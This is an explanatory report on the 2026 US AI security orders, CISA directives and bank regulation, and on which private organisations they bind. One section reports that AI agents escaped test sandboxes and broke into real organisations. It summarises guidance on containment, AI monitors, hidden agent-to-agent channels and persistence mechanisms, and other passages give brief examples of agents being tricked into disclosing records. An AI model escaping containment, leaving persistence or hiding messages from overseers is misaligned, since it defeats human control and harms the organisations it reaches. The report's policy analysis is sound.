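# Extending government AI security standards to private organisations

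## What government AI security standards are and whom they bind

Government AI security standards are official documents on how to protect artificial intelligence systems from theft, tampering and disruption. Some are compulsory, but many are only advice. In the United States, the federal government writes most of them for its own agencies, while private companies build and run most of the systems. Extending the standards to those companies requires a legal instrument that can oblige them to comply, and these instruments differ considerably in which companies they bind.

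To see the differences, suppose a small community bank serves one locality and has a state charter and $600 million in assets. It licenses a language model from a vendor and uses it to build a customer-service agent, an AI system that acts through software tools instead of only producing text. The agent answers questions, looks up account records and can block a lost card.

### What AI security means

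The definition of "AI security" used here comes from section 6(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which instructs military and intelligence agencies on their use of AI and does not bind our bank. AI security there means applying appropriate protections across the "AI technology stack" so that AI systems keep their confidentiality, integrity and availability "from design through deployment". The stack runs from chips, servers and cloud services, through the pipelines that carry and label data, to models and finally applications. Our bank controls only the applications. It never sees the model's training data and does not own the servers, so much of its AI security depends on its vendor.

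Confidentiality, integrity and availability predate the current interest in AI. Congress defined them for federal computer systems in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), and the definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on access and disclosure. It fails if a stranger persuades the bank's agent to read out another customer's balance. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. An attacker damages it by adding a false page to the documents the agent uses to answer questions, so that the agent gives customers a fraudster's phone number. Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding the agent with junk requests when customers need to block stolen cards.

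Official texts often mix AI security with the use of AI to defend other computer systems. HiddenLayer's *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* separates the two. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models and has a commercial interest in this distinction, but it is sound, because AI tools may help to detect intruders on a network without protecting the model itself from theft, poisoning or manipulation. The White House's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is largely about AI as a defensive tool. If our bank used such a tool to find holes in its network, its customer-service agent might be just as easy to trick as before.

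AI safety is a wider subject than AI security because it includes harm that an AI system does when nobody has attacked it. An agent that quotes a false interest rate has a security fault if an outsider planted the rate, and a safety or reliability fault if the agent invented it. In NSPM-11 the White House combines the two. A single paragraph calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for testing that assures confidentiality and availability, while the definition of "AI incident response" covers technical malfunctions as well as attacks. Combining them makes some sense, because the bank's staff may not know for days which kind of fault they are dealing with.

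### The instruments, ranked by legal force

Seven kinds of official instrument matter for AI security. The table ranks them by how strongly they can bind a private company, weakest first.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who must obey | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Any agency | Nobody | Nothing, by itself |
| Technical standard | The standards institute NIST, or a private standards body | Federal agencies, once the government formally adopts it; companies only where a contract or law requires it | Adverse audits for an agency; for a company, whatever the contract or law provides |
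| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies and officials | Officials answer to the president |
| Binding operational directive | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security | Civilian federal agencies | Reports to the White House budget office and Congress |
| Contract clause | The agency that is buying | The company that signs, and its subcontractors where the clause extends to them | Termination, damages, loss of future work |
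| Regulation | An agency using power that Congress gave it | Everyone in the class it covers | Orders or fines from the regulator |
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Whomever it names | Penalties or liability, through regulators and courts |

The ranking is rough because how strongly a rule binds is separate from whom it binds. FISMA is at the strongest end because it is a statute, but its duties fall on agencies, and a bank can ignore it. A contract clause has no authority over the general public, but the company that signed it may find it more pressing than any statute. The same text can also be mandatory for one organisation and advisory for another. The U.S. Code's *§ 3554. Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of an agency to comply with the information security standards that the government has formally adopted, but those standards are only advice to a bank.

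CISA's latest binding operational directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), applies only to federal civilian agencies. Issued on 10 June, it tells them to patch software flaws in order of risk, with a three-day deadline for the worst. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," Chris Butera, the CISA official responsible, told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA encouraged everyone else, from the armed forces to local utilities, to follow the directive. In its public notice, CISA (2026) described the directive's methods as practical tools for any organisation.

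Binding directives do not guarantee compliance, even inside government. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the patching directive that CISA issued in 2021 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines. Starks (2026), in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reported in October that, according to government auditors, federal agencies had not taken required security steps for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A legal duty on companies would not guarantee compliance either.

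Directives to agencies first affect companies through contract clauses. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that BOD 26-04 does not apply to federal contractors. But CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that the firms running agency systems can support compliance, and Wiley Rein expected new terms to follow. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that vets cloud services for government use, announced that it would make matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. None of these requirements bind a cloud provider that sells nothing to the government.

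Banking shows the difference between regulation and guidance. A codified rule legally requires banks to tell their regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators have promised to tell banks about their own breaches within 72 hours, but in a memo that nobody can enforce.

### The limits of an executive order

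An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can have the force of law only if the president uses a power that the Constitution grants or that Congress has delegated. Such orders govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee description that is still widely accepted and is quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014). Calling the document a memorandum, as with NSPM-11, makes little legal difference.

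The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the president. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected that remedy for labour disputes five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has since become the usual test. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against the will of Congress.

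A president who ordered every bank to test its AI agents would need to point to a statute that gives the executive branch power over banks' security, and a regulator acting under that statute would normally impose the duty on banks. Without such a statute, the order would rest on whatever independent constitutional power the president could show, which seems limited for a small lender's internal software.

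The government can choose its suppliers and set contract terms, so it can use procurement to require AI security standards even where it can't impose them directly, but this power has limits. Relying on a broad procurement statute, President Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. A federal appeals court struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* because it conflicted with employers' right under labour law to hire permanent replacements. A president who wanted to put AI security terms into federal contracts would therefore need a procurement power that covered them, and the terms could not conflict with another statute.

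A later president can also generally revoke or change any executive order (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*), and NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced an earlier national security memorandum. A company has reason to consider this before spending money on compliance.

Executive Order 14409 keeps within these limits. It directs agencies and invites AI developers to join a voluntary framework. Under section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing of new models. Outsiders cannot enforce the order in court because its closing provisions disclaim any such right.

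### What FISMA covers

The FISMA statute makes CISA's directives binding on agencies. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems in proportion to the harm a breach would do. The director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, oversees security policies, and the Secretary of Homeland Security administers them and develops the binding directives. Each agency must test its controls at least once a year, undergo an independent annual evaluation and report to Congress. After a major incident, it has seven days to notify the relevant congressional committees.

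National security systems, which serve intelligence, cryptologic or military purposes, follow separate rules, and CISA's directives do not apply to them. The classification depends on a system's function, so a payroll system does not qualify just because it processes soldiers' pay.

For companies, the most important phrase in FISMA is "on behalf of an agency", which extends the law beyond systems an agency runs itself to those a contractor operates for it. If a federal department hired our bank to operate a benefits-payment system, the department's FISMA duties would cover that system, and the department would have to pass the requirements on to the bank by contract. FISMA would not cover the bank's customer-service agent, which works for the bank's own customers.

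### Four kinds of private organisation

Because the instruments reach companies so unevenly, it helps to separate four kinds of private organisation.

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. A flaw or theft at one of them can affect everyone who builds on its models. The White House has so far mainly sought their voluntary cooperation. NSPM-11 directs agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies.

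Critical infrastructure operators provide services whose failure would harm the public, such as power, water, banking and hospital care. They need not be large. Executive Order 14409 gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, so our bank belongs in this group. How far the law binds an operator depends heavily on whether its industry has a regulator with power over security.

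Government contractors are the easiest private organisations to reach because they have agreed to contract terms. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. The agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

Ordinary businesses that use AI, such as a furniture shop with a chatbot or an accountant who has a model summarise invoices, are by far the most numerous. No federal AI security standard addresses them directly, but they are subject to general law on matters such as fraud and consumer protection.

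A company can belong to more than one group. An AI developer that sells its model to the Department of War is a contractor for that purpose and may owe the department protections it does not owe its other customers.

### What binds the community bank

Nothing that the White House or CISA issued in June 2026 obliges our bank to secure its agent. Executive Order 14409 mentions community banks only to help them obtain cybersecurity tools, and BOD 26-04 is good advice for the bank, not a requirement. The bank's regulators are the officials with real authority over it.

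In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), revised their guidance on model risk management, which concerns how banks test and oversee the models they rely on. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC described as too new and fast-moving. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) applies the guidance to all community banks, subject to its stated limits, but the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, fifty times the size of ours. Even where it applies, the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, according to a summary for community bankers, ICBA's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance*.

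KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that regulators can still criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of law. The 36-hour breach rule also applies whether or not AI was involved. If the bank determined at 8 p.m. on a Friday that it had suffered a serious breach through its agent, it would have until 8 a.m. on Sunday to tell its regulator. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to protect customers' personal information, including the account records that the agent reads. These obligations concern outcomes and customer data, and none of them specifies how to secure an AI agent.

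State examiners have gone into more detail. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, ours included, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners can choose whether to use them. The playbook has no legal force, but it may still affect what banks do, because a small bank that expects an examiner to ask how it limits its AI agent's access will probably want an answer ready.

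By the autumn, there was disagreement about whether this was enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Federal regulators had spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, and a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank. Harker's case is weaker if those policies stay in place, because tools are of limited use to examiners who must meet a high standard before using them.

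For a bank that rents its AI model, the supplier matters as much as the examiner. In September 2026, federal regulators proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside firms, along with a statement on community banks' dealings with their core service providers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They extended the comment period in November, so the text was not yet final. Until the guidance is final, and quite possibly afterwards, a bank's strongest control over its vendor's security is the terms of its contract.

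## What the US orders and guidance of 2026 ask of agencies and companies

Current federal policy on AI security dates mainly from June 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June and NSPM-11 on 5 June, and CISA issued its patching directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June. Advice on testing AI agents followed in October. Almost all the requirements in these documents apply to officials. Most of what they ask of companies is voluntary, although companies that sell to military and intelligence agencies can lose their contracts.

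### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had breakthrough cybersecurity abilities, which hackers could also use. Concern about the model began the process that led to the order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. White House staff disagreed for weeks about how forceful the response should be. An early draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing for new models, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House scrapped that draft in May, and Trump signed a voluntary version without ceremony.

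The table sets out the operative clauses, with the deadlines counted from 2 June.

| Clause | Who must act | What they must do | Due | Companies' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | 2 July | None |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Do the same for the department's own systems | 2 July | None |
| 2(c) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives and guidance, expand AI-enabled defences, make security tools easier to obtain | 2 July | Infrastructure operators may accept the tools |
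| 2(d) | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July | Invitation to AI companies and infrastructure operators |
| 2(e) | White House budget office | Look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | 2 July | Developers may apply |
| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | None |
| 3(a) | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Create a classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | 1 August | Developers may receive results |
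| 3(b) | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary framework for early government access to models | 1 August | Invitation to AI developers |
| 4 | Attorney General | Prioritise the prosecution of AI-assisted hacking | No date | Existing criminal law applies to everyone |

In each of these clauses, the subject of "shall" is a federal official or committee. The order uses "voluntary" twice, and Just Security, an online law and policy journal, observes that both uses are in the order's key operative provisions, which cover the clearinghouse and access to models.

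Some of the commands are too vague for anyone outside government to check whether they have been followed. Clauses 2(a) and 2(b) require defence officials to take "appropriate and expeditious action", which almost any activity would satisfy. Clause 2(c) is more concrete because it calls for binding operational directives.

CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days after the order, well before the deadline. The directive sets a three-day limit for patching the worst software flaws. It covers software in general, and it relates to AI mainly because slow patching leaves an agency exposed for longer if attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws faster. But an agency could meet every patching deadline and still run an AI agent that a stranger can persuade to disclose records, because no patch exists for that kind of weakness.

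The rest of clause 2(c) requires CISA to make security tools easier for state and local authorities and infrastructure operators to obtain. These tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so CISA might help our community bank get a very capable model that could search its network for security holes, though the bank could refuse.

When several companies use AI tools to scan the same widely used software, they duplicate work and overwhelm its maintainers with reports of the same flaw. Clause 2(d) therefore requires the clearinghouse to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. If a model found a flaw in the open-source software that our bank's customer-service agent runs on, the clearinghouse could verify it and press for a quick repair. The clause doesn't let the clearinghouse compel the maintainers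 to write the patch or the bank to install it.

The penalties behind Section 4 come from existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. They apply to people who use AI to break into computer systems. The section carries no penalty for companies with poor defences.

### Early access to frontier models

Section 3 of the order comes closest to regulating AI developers. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials, and uses a classified process to measure the models' cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. Since the benchmark is secret, a developer cannot work out from public documents whether its model will pass the threshold and has to ask.

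The framework in clause 3(b) lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. They can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the second option, the government's window comes before a developer releases a covered model to selected organisations, a stage that press reports often omit when they shorten the rule to 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give the model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the window could run from 1 September to 1 October, closing a month before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five. The clause gives officials no power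 to extend the period or to block a release if they dislike what they find.

Section 3(c) says that the order gives no authority for compulsory licensing. The White House gave up little by including it, because the order relies on no statute that would support a licensing scheme. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to impose licensing without such a statute.

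But section 3(c) governs only how section 3 is read, so officials can still use their powers under other laws, and they did so almost at once. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

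The Center for American Progress describes the result as a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, and calls it a stark contradiction of the order. The order's wording doesn't support the charge of contradiction, because export controls have their own legal basis and using them does not conflict with a clause about how to read section 3. The Center argues more convincingly that a developer that has just watched a rival lose access to its market has good reason to agree when officials ask for a delay. OpenAI's statement confirms that officials asked and that the company complied, but not that it did so out of fear of export controls. The Center infers that motive from the timing.

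Critics outside the left share the complaint. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

### What NSPM-11 adds

NSPM-11 governs the "national security enterprise", its term for the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems. Its main purpose is to speed up these agencies' use of AI. The duties that concern private companies are in three clauses.

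Clause 4(c) covers voluntary security partnerships with companies and attaches no penalty to refusing. Defence, energy and intelligence officials had until 3 October 2026 to develop the partnerships, which are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI. The clause singles out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Under a partnership, the government might share intelligence about attackers, help vet a company's staff, take part in mock attacks on its systems or improve the physical and digital security of its data centres. A frontier developer would gain much expertise that it could not easily buy.

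Clause 3(b), which covers termination for companies that repeatedly violate the policies in section 2, is much stronger. Agencies can terminate for default, which puts the blame on the contractor, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head who grants a temporary exception must report it in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

It is less clear what a company must do to keep its contract, because section 2 addresses agencies and covers much more than security. It requires agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also forbids using AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias. A supplier with excellent defences could therefore put its contract at risk by keeping a remote off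 switch. The approval rule might also delay security fixes, because a supplier that found a dangerous flaw in a deployed model would need permission before making any material change to fix it. A contract could grant that permission in advance.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the memorandum's four themes (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) would probably become requirements in government contracts. It advised AI suppliers to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to follow the drafting closely.

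Clause 5(e) is the closest thing in the memorandum to a general AI security standard. It requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the director of the NSA to write a joint strategy, with implementation guidance that sets baseline AI security practices. The aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the country's most critical AI systems. The officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit a text for four White House officials to review "prior to publication". The clause sets no date for publication, so a company outside government cannot tell from the deadline whether the practices exist.

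The baseline will bind agencies first, but it could also affect suppliers. A company that wants to sell to several intelligence agencies will probably find it cheaper to build one product that meets the baseline than to negotiate with each agency separately. Secrecy limits how far the baseline can spread, because the White House also ordered a classified annex and testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", and companies whose staff lack security clearances cannot design products to meet rules they are not allowed to read.

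Other clauses call for faster purchasing. Within the same 120 days, the agencies had to revise their purchasing procedures to adopt the newest models from several vendors quickly, and close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can use. Officials under orders to buy faster may have less patience for long security reviews, unless the baseline is ready in time to make those reviews routine.

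### The October guidance on testing AI agents

In the summer of 2026, agents from several AI companies escaped from tests and broke into real organisations. In mid-October, CISA, the NSA and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, published joint advice on containing such agents. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The advice is entirely voluntary, and CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

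The advice concerns sandboxes, isolated computer environments where developers can test an agent without exposing real systems to it. The agencies want security teams to assess both the model and the successive layers around it, which are the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host computer and the network. Each layer can have its own controls. If a developer asks an agent to attack a mock bank website and forgets to remove a web-browsing tool from the harness, the network can still block the connection to the internet, and the host can record the attempt.

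The agencies also recommend monitoring tools outside the test environment that check whether a model has reached tools or privileges it should not have. They advise testers to search their systems for hidden channels through which agents could leave messages for one another, and for "persistence mechanisms", meaning anything an agent leaves behind to keep its access. Cybersecurity experts had told CyberScoop that the environments used over the summer lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring, so this part of the guidance addresses known failures.

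The agencies also recommend that developers not rely only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the model under test, which is harder to follow. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that the industry does almost exactly this, because the tests produce too much data for researchers to read. The agencies did not ask for people to review all of it. The experts CyberScoop consulted favoured a mixture of human oversight, technical controls and AI monitors. In practice that probably means using AI to sort the records and people to examine whatever it flags, with hard limits on the network in case both miss something.

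Developers should also have people and AI systems attack the controls before putting them into use. The agencies would allow AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. This condition is sensible because an AI system testing the controls might also get past them.

Under the guidance, companies should also write shutdown policies that set out in advance when to take a test or a model offline. Without such a policy, an engineer who notices something odd at night has to decide whether a vague suspicion justifies stopping an expensive experiment. Senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, but only after staff have explained the risks to them.

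The agencies want developers to be more open to outside examination of their controls and monitoring. Critics had already complained that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations for such audits, including METR and Redwood Research, and asked why the companies did not use established incident-response firms. An auditor of agent tests needs to understand both ordinary intrusions, which those firms know more about, and how models behave when they work around a restriction, which the research groups have studied for longer.

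None of this applies directly to our bank, which does not test frontier models. It still matters to the bank, because a developer with weak test environments may supply the bank's vendor.

### Whether the clearinghouse and the framework operate

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the deadline for forming it, and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerability reports. The announcement named no participating companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to take part, and that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them. The administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's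 existing programmes.

The question about data is serious because a central list of unpatched flaws in banks and power stations would be an obvious target for thieves. The law firm McDonald Hopkins also noted in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the system was not open to the public and that its eventual users were uncertain. Our bank belongs to one of the groups the order meant to help, but it could not have learned from the launch whether it was allowed to report a flaw.

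A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Even that modest benefit would matter to a small bank with two or three technical staff and hundreds of alerts.

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws and is separate from the framework for access to models, which had its own 60-day deadline, as the law firm K&L Gates (2026) pointed out. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House declined to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmark. Forlini (2026) reported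 that the details would go only to a select group of companies that might choose to take part. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

The known contents of the framework come from people who attended briefings. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a model is covered if it is closed (its developer does not release it for others to download and run), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". This description is also hard to reconcile with the order, under which the NSA director applies a threshold for cyber capabilities. The classified part may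 resolve this, but a developer outside the briefings cannot find out.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap because, as Nolan observed, it exempts from review the Chinese models that worry Washington most, the open releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. However, a voluntary American framework was unlikely to bring those companies in anyway. The exclusion also spares American developers of open models a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed products that appear to have government approval.

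One reported condition resembles an AI security standard. During the 30-day review, covered models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of everyone who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to include the developer's own staff, which would make the condition much broader by restricting how a private company uses its own unreleased model. The order's wording suggests a narrower reading, since it mentions cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements only as conditions on the government's access.

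OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting on 4 August, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House had been publicly urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. The government has not published a list of submitted models, which would be stronger evidence of participation than agreement in a meeting. Companies with less advanced systems appeared likely to be left out.

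The administration continued to rely on companies' consent in the autumn. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Two weeks later, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). The guidance on test environments, released the same week, recommended independent testing but did not require it.

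Two later presidential memoranda left this balance largely unchanged. One from June, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), sets out who is responsible for the cybersecurity of national security systems and holds their owners and operators to the requirements. The other, from 12 August, creates a programme to enlist vetted companies in government cyber operations against international criminal groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House deploys private companies to help crack down on cybersecurity breaches* (2026). That programme is separate from the question of how well companies secure their own AI.

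### The task force and the missing agency

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The plan did not include CISA, the agency that the executive order had put in charge of helping critical infrastructure operators.

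CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that, according to experts, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. A hospital or water company that wants advice on an AI tool needs a government contact who knows its systems and will respond, and a new group of White House advisers has to build those relationships from scratch.

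CISA may also have had less to offer than its legal role implies. The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said in May that the agency lacked the "bench strength" to contribute to AI policy. In the same article, Suzanne Spaulding, who once led the office that became CISA, argued that the agency should help develop the government's plan instead of waiting for orders. Leaving CISA out because it is weak would weaken it further, and the executive order still gives it work on the directives, the clearinghouse and the classified benchmark. By late November, there was also turnover among senior cybersecurity officials,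 and *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a leadership vacuum in federal cybersecurity.

So far, the task force has mainly held discussions. At a meeting on 12 November, members considered how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Emil Michael, the vice chair and the Pentagon's technology chief, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The group also discussed letting infrastructure operators disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

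That second idea depends partly on Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets businesses share information about threats with one another and with the government, and shields their defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules. When the task force met, the act was due to expire in December. If it lapses, a bank that wants to report a strange attack on its AI agent will have to ask its lawyers first, and they may well advise against reporting it.

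## How cybersecurity vendors responded

Executive Order 14409 leaves most decisions about AI security to companies, which often take advice from their security vendors. Our community bank may well hear more about the order from its vendors than from CISA. *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny* (Tarre, 2026), published on the trade site SecurityBrief nine days after the signing, collects comments from seven people at six companies. Ten more people commented in SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to New Trump AI Cybersecurity Executive Order*.

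Companies send such comments to journalists partly for publicity, so the seventeen speakers are not a representative sample of the industry. Their comments do show what vendors wanted potential customers to hear. Some defended the order's voluntary approach, some told customers to act before any law required it, and a few wanted enforcement. The largest group, six of the seventeen, shifted the discussion from frontier models to the data, code and interfaces around them.

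### Support for a voluntary scheme

Shayne Higdon is chief executive of Wallarm, which protects APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data and commands. Higdon praised the plan to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, most of which cannot afford them, and was glad the White House had avoided a licensing regime. But Higdon summed up the plan as "Good intentions, unproven mechanism." It depends on AI developers and infrastructure operators choosing to take part.

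Higdon also said that section 3(c) "explicitly bars" compulsory approval of new models. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes the clause, which is narrower than Higdon's description because it leaves powers under other laws untouched.

Higdon's best point was that the government's clearinghouse for software flaws would be a valuable target, because it would hold flaws that had not yet been patched. Ben Bernstein of Huntress, which watches smaller companies' networks for intruders, raised the same concern separately. The White House did not address it at the July launch. The danger depends heavily on how long each flaw goes unpatched, because a stolen list of patched flaws is worth much less.

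The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicted that frontier developers would participate, if only to avoid stricter regulation. The agreement that developers reportedly reached with the White House in August fits that prediction, but it is weak evidence about Higdon's other group, the infrastructure operators, who have less to gain from pleasing Washington.

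Mike McNeil of Fleet Device Management had a different objection. He argued that if officials designate some models as uniquely powerful, the label becomes a marketing advantage and companies will lobby for it. That risk exists even if participation is voluntary.

Jay Bavisi, the founder of EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, opposed further regulation but complained that the government's scheme was too narrow. Bavisi said nobody was vetting Chinese and other foreign models, which already run on American cloud platforms. Bavisi confused the clearinghouse with the separate framework for access to models, but the objection still holds because the framework reportedly excludes open models. Bavisi wanted American companies to govern their own use of AI, which could help because a buyer can test a model wherever it comes from.

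### The figure for Chinese models

Bavisi also said that Chinese models had gone from 2% to 45% of global API traffic in a year. The figures probably come from Digital Applied's *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026* (2026), which reported in April that the Chinese share had risen from under 2% to over 45%. But that was the share on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account.

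OpenRouter handled only a small part of the world's traffic. Digital Applied's numbers imply a weekly total of about 20 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models process. In May, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that Google's own model APIs processed roughly 19 billion tokens a minute. That is about 190 trillion a week, nearly ten times as many as OpenRouter. If OpenRouter and Google were the whole market, the Chinese models' 45% share of OpenRouter's traffic would be about 4% of the total. Their real global share is unknown, because Chinese developers also serve a great deal of traffic directly.

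The rise also took longer than a year. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's records, found that Chinese open models' weekly share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, averaged 13% over the following year and approached 30% in some weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese models had 4.5% of US companies' traffic on the platform in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from early February 2026.

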